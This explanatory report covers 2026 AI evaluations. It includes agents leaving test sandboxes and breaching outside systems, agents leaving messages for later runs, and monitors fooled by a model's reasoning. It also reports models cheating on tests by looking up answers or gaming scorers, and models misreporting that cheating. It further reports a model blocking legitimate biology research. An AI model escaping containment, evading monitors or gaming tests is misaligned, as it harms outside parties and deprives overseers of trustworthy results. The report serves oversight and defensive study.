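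OpenAI discovered the breach in August and wrote to a public government mailbox on 10 September. Albanese disclosed it on 23 September, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that three other government systems might have been affected. Australia set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, before the government knew about the breach of its own website.

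All these cases come from developers' or governments' tests, and there is little public evidence of the same behaviour in ordinary use. UK AISI saw no clear indication of it outside testing. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies examine their own tests more closely than they can examine millions of customers' sessions, and the public record of even those tests depends on disclosure. For instance, OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026).

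### Building a sandbox

Testers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep a model from reaching outside systems. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for building sandboxes and responding when they fail. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

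The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent oversteps its limits without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the agent then counts as instructed. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

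The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure for sandboxes where possible. Testers create a new virtual machine for a run and delete it afterwards, so that the next agent can't use files or programs the last one left behind. This works only if agents can't leave things anywhere else. At OpenAI, agents used a shared service that kept running after individual runs ended. In the British incident, an agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

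Within the machine, testers should give an agent only the files, accounts and tools its task requires, a principle called least privilege, so that it gains little if it takes over the whole machine. The agencies single out any channel that would let an agent copy model weights or run a model unsupervised. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also says it wants to keep the keys that connect the sandbox to its models outside the sandbox.

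The next layer controls the network. An allowlist names the few destinations an agent may contact and blocks everything else, and the permitted traffic passes through a monitored gateway. Anthropic's default for outside evaluators is stricter. It permits a connection only to the model itself, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. A working allowlist would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents and probably most of the British one. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandbox already blocked the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service they were allowed to use, which fetched software packages. Each permitted destination is a possible way out, so the agencies tell operators to expect agents to find such weaknesses frequently.

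Tight network controls can make a test less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access. UK AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to each evaluation. After its incident, UK AISI decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of treating it as the default for cyber ranges. It is also building finer controls over where agents can go online.

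Testers also need to see what is happening while they can still stop it. The practices call for monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the machine and the network, with logs that agents can't alter. They also suggest placing decoys, called "canaries", where no agent should be, so that any contact with one raises an alarm. UK AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the fact. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

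Monitors that rely on reasoning can be misled by the model they watch. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. The agencies recommend attacking one's own monitors to find such gaps, and treating anything the model writes as a possible attack on the monitor.

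When an alarm sounds, the practices call for automatically shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents. Operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue shows the risk of leaving shutdowns to the staff on duty. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before restarting, operators should check that every layer works and that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's restart in July would probably have failed such a check.

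Some precautions concern the task more than the sandbox. ExploitGym has 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. In several of the British runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. Anthropic and UK AISI now want testers to confirm that a task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic also asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. Before the real test, testers should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

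These measures cover organisations that run agents. The Mitiga executive objects that the October practices offer little to the companies and agencies that agents break into, none of which were training or testing anything. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also raised the problem that cutting off one machine may not be enough once an agent has access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

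The government's practices are voluntary, but a developer can make its own rules a condition of access. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them with new rules in place. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules. As worded, the request covers government institutes, so a company that volunteers for government testing can also set some of the rules for it.

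## What do the cyber tests measure, and what have they found?

Government cyber tests measure how far a model can get in attacking a practice target without human help. The targets range from puzzles that an expert can solve in minutes to simulated company networks. Models have improved very fast on all of them. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network, which has security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

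### From puzzles to networks

Cybench is a widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions for humans. Each challenge hides a string, called the flag, and scoring is easy because a model's answer is either right or wrong. But each challenge covers only a skill or two, and Cybench no longer distinguishes between the best models. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Chris Meserole (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete every task. CAISI now uses a harder set, CTF-Archive, which has 285 challenges from an Arizona State University platform.

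Other tests focus on exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to make a system do something its owner didn't intend. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. Its task is to build the most powerful attack it can, not to find the flaw. The easiest steps are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Harder ones are reading and writing memory at will and taking control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. The hardest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. CAISI checks for 16 of these milestones and reports the percentage a model reaches, so a model can get a fair score without producing a complete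 attack.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills over a long operation. UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and UK AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Testers record how many steps the model completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

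### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. They published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's highest level, on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

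Even so, Kimi K3 finished the whole range in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven of ten for the best American models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It also did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier model with public weights, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

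The testers called these results preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The Last Ones is also easier than a real network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately left a path through it.

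### How much can ten runs show?

One success in ten runs is weak evidence about how often Kimi K3 would succeed over hundreds of runs. The result is reasonably compatible with any true success rate in the 95% confidence interval, which extends from 0.25% to 44.5%. At the lower rate, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, and at the higher rate, it would have only a 2.5% chance of finishing no more than once.

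The intervals for the American models are also wide, about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten runs and 35% to 93% for seven. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as one success against six about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 trails, because it counts every run, including unfinished ones.

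An attacker can also try more than once. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network the failed attempts might alert someone, but the range doesn't model that.

### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI also combines each model's results from many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers, with models in place of students.

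Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success p is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in capability always multiplies the odds by the same amount. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit its table of results, then rescales them so that a 400-point gain in capability multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

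Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of √10, or about 3.16, to 1, which is a chance of 3.16 / 4.16, or about 76%. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, a 91% chance. On a much harder task, where the first model has a 1% chance, the model 400 points higher has only about a 9% chance.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave overall scores of 1260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 999 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 800 to DeepSeek's model, each with a margin of just under 30 points either way. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Cyber tasks count for one-fifth of the overall score, alongside software engineering, natural science, abstract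 reasoning and mathematics. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber capability alone.

The method lets CAISI compare models that took different tests and estimate results it didn't fully measure. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive from a subset of the tasks. But the formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every task. It also can't compensate for missing data, so Kimi K3's cyber score, which depends entirely on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, has a wider margin of error than the others.

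### How the main models compare

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for several American models as a comparison. The figures below are percentages, with standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
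| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no result | 32 (estimate) |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive is small enough to be chance, while Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is about ten times the combined standard error. Mythos Preview was therefore clearly better at building exploits, and the two models were roughly equal at solving puzzles. A single capability score would not show this difference. Gaps of two or three points between reports mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment later the same month.

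UK AISI's tests put the same two American models at the top. On its expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, as UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes. The published results on that range are:

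| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 2, later given as 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that involves industrial control systems, in three of ten runs. The first version had got stuck in the office part of that network. Anthropic hadn't launched a new model in between, so a government that tests each product only once, before release, can miss a change in capability.

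Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and would probably have got further with more. Its scores therefore probably understate what it can do, particularly for an attacker with a large budget.

In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), two models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The two models were also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

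These models' safeguards offered little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without stating one. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

Less is public about Anthropic's Claude 5 models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Claude Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. UK AISI ran Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges in July 2026, but that was the test in which agents acted against outsiders.

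### Zero Energy, a hardened network

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, because The Last Ones could no longer show whether a model would cope with real defences. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual computers. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

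OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate starts at about 74%, so luck isn't a plausible explanation for its results.

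The models had no login details and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the top administrator account in the research network. UK AISI gave them no plan, and they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

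The range was weaker than UK AISI intended because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and it had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers would encounter. But they also had no internet access, no human guidance and only a basic set-up, and an attacker could provide more of any of these.

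The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many real networks have worse security than Zero Energy. Haigh also expected models with public weights to reach similar capabilities during 2027.

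A private test found similar progress. Irregular, the firm that built the environments in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile systems. Because these were real products, the flaws could not have been planted for the test.

### Was 2026 a jump or the continuation of a trend?

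Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that nobody should have been surprised. In early 2025, researchers predicted that by early 2026 the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. AI had also been finding real vulnerabilities for nearly two years. One system found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 flaws in open-source software by August 2025.

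UK AISI's measurements are evidence against part of this argument. It estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. This raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). UK AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

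It also could not say how far they had exceeded the trend, because its tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Estimates at the long end of the range depend on those six tasks, and human experts have been timed on only a few of them.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem when used as evidence for Meserole's view. Scores can't exceed 100%, so even a large improvement looks small near the top. Mythos Preview scored 93% against a predicted 87%, which doubles the odds of solving a task, from about 7 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The benchmark also measures bug-fixing, which is only part of what an attacker does.

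Cyber ranges can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model has to complete the entire attack to count as successful. If a model had one chance at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, it would finish about 3% of the time at 90% reliability per step, and about 52% of the time at 98%. In real runs, a model can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others. But steady improvement can still turn almost certain failure into frequent success within one generation of models.

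Meserole is right about the direction of progress, which anyone following the benchmarks could see. The speed of progress makes a stronger case for a jump. UK AISI follows these capabilities as closely as anyone, yet it had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time. Two models then beat the new estimate, and two more solved a range it had expected to remain difficult for longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes UK AISI describing the period since April 2026 as "a rapid advance in cyber capability".

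The improvement doesn't seem limited to one company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's within weeks, and that UK AISI sees cyber skill increasingly as a by-product of better programming and autonomy in general. Sceptics mentioned by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5's release didn't cause a cyber catastrophe, which is a reasonable objection to the more alarming predictions. However, the harm a model does depends on its safeguards and who uses it, as well as on its skill.

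### Looking up the answers

A model can also score well by cheating. In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the records of its earlier tests for cases where agents had done so, and staff checked each success it identified. On Cybench, they found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up the solution online in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 in one. Competitors often publish walkthroughs after a hacking contest, and in one run GPT-5 downloaded such a page, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI found no other model that had succeeded this way.

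Some agents passed tests without solving them as intended. In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular known vulnerability, but the scoring program checks only the effect on the target. GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted that as a solution. Several other models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, found similar shortcuts in CAISI's set of 15 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't test hacking, o3 copied from newer versions of the code in two tasks, and o4-mini passed five tasks by satisfying the automatic checks without properly fixing the bug.

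These counts are too low to overturn the main findings. Three looked-up answers would add at most 7.5 percentage points to a score on 40 tasks, and less if the model attempted each task several times. But CAISI's search may have missed cases, and failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model it examined tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, though none guessed correctly.

By July 2026, every model that UK AISI had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks the rules or falls outside the task, such as attacking the testing software, without assuming that the model meant to deceive. More capable models didn't cheat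 more often, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI staff therefore read through the records before publishing a capability result. To their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, but they say they can vouch only for what they were able to detect. Testers working to a release date may not have time for this checking.

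### Mostly foreign models

Most of the model evaluations CAISI has published concern Chinese models. It reported on three DeepSeek models in autumn 2025, then on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. In its first years, the institute also published reports on American models. UK AISI (2026) lists two joint evaluations with it from late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release.

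CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, after officials had told it in June to stop publishing. Both models are Chinese, so in practice the halt seems to have restricted findings about American models more.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are useful because they check developers' claims. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public, put the gap at about eight months. The US government publishes no comparable series checking what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google claim about new models, so Americans depend largely on UK AISI, private testers such as Irregular, and the companies themselves for that information.

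CAISI probably keeps its most sensitive findings private, including any dangerous skill it found in an unreleased American model and whether the developer dealt with it before release. The NSA's cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier covers only publicly released models, so the eight-month gap doesn't account for models that American companies had built but not yet released.

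## What do the biological, chemical and nuclear tests measure, and what have they found?

Tests of biological, chemical and nuclear risk measure how much weapons expertise a model can give someone who lacks it. On written biology tests, the best models now outscore human specialists. The largest public laboratory trial found that models helped beginners much less than one would expect from those scores. That trial used models from mid-2025, and there is little public evidence of how much newer, more capable models would help beginners.

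### Why nobody can run the full test

Biologists can't check a weapon plan by carrying it out, because they would have to make the weapon. Instead, they test separate steps, work with harmless substitutes, or ask specialists to grade the written plan. In cyber tests, testers can let a model attack a simulated network, see whether it takes control, then delete the network and start again.

The test questions are hazardous because a good question about a dangerous pathogen reveals which step is difficult, and the answer key contains the solution. Testers therefore keep much of this material private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the scoring.

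In nuclear testing, where much of the expertise is classified, a company may not even know which of its model's answers are dangerous.

### Questions and plans on paper

The least realistic tests are sets of expert questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology, many with images. Human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 (59% to 56%), so differences of a few points mean very little.

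These tests, like the older cyber benchmarks, have become too easy for the best models. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to examine two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's fixed question sets.

Long planning tasks are closer to real work. SecureBio and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science, helped Anthropic build two tasks in which a model must design a complex virology process from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. A related test checks whether a model can design DNA that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten target pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire this test because its automatic marking may reject designs that would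 work and accept some that wouldn't.

Human specialists can catch such errors, but they disagree with one another. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so with a panel this small, the choice of experts can change the result.

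Troubleshooting tests measure how well a model can explain why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it, help a beginner would normally get from an experienced colleague. In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting, answering open-ended questions and writing protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions).

UK AISI also found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is a large effect, but it concerns only the written plan, which someone would still have to carry out.

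### Beginners in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do the physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet.

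The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

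The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

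The interval is so wide because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Given the success rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks.

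Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

Session records help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the weeks, opinions of the models' usefulness fell among people who had them and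 rose among people who didn't.

### What the trial implies for newer models

Most of the models in the trial were from the same generation as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

The trial is still good evidence that models can beat experts on biology benchmarks without turning beginners into competent virologists, as happened in mid-2025. A high written score in late 2026 doesn't prove that models can now give beginners that competence.

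It is much weaker evidence about the size of the uplift today, because the obstacles have probably changed at different speeds. Pipetting and keeping cells free of contamination are still manual skills, but choosing the right DNA sequence is a reasoning problem, and models have improved at that. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave Mythos 5.1 a set of unpublished RNA sequences with measured scores and asked it to predict the scores of others and design better ones. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of the 57 human specialists who had taken the same test. If the Boston trial were repeated with such a model, participants would probably receive fewer wrong sequences, but we can't tell from this how many more would finish.

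The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic in 2026 still found tenfold scaling errors and quantities that the model had guessed. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them into later work.

Other trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a marker molecule, with or without help from a reasoning model. According to Hong and colleagues, the earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview includes two biological uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario.

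Large trials also take too long to guide a release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a successor to the models in the trial.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic sorts models by two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

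Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is partly a precaution. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has such capabilities, so it applies the matching protections anyway. These include real-time filters, checks on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. This approach seems sensible given how wide the intervals were in the Boston trial.

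The CB-2 decision depends more on judgement. Anthropic sets thresholds for its automated tests in advance, and Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold in both parts of Dyno's RNA task. But Anthropic considers such a pass necessary, not sufficient, for CB-2. It kept the model below that level because experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, misjudged which details mattered, offered overoptimistic plans and sometimes misreported the conclusions of earlier research.

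The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is similarly mixed. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a research problem, and most participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without it (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans would still mostly fail.

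The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. But he asks what result would have changed the company's mind, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The objection is strong, because weaknesses such as poor judgement have no score at which they stop counting as evidence that a model falls short, so a company could keep finding them in every new model. Anthropic also updated its definition of the higher threshold in 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so verdicts from before and after the change are harder to compare.

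Anthropic has also become less confident, calling its decision on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it restricted access to advanced biology for Mythos 5 and its successors without declaring that they had reached CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit, with warning levels between the two thresholds based on which obstacles a model has removed. That would partly answer Mowshowitz, because outsiders could see a model approaching CB-2.

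The restrictions also affect legitimate scientists. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust.

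### What outsiders contributed

Private organisations did most of the outside biology work that Anthropic has described. SecureBio and Dyno supplied tests, and Frontier Design, a consultancy, ran the team exercise for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran most of that model's evaluations itself and made the final decision on its risk level.

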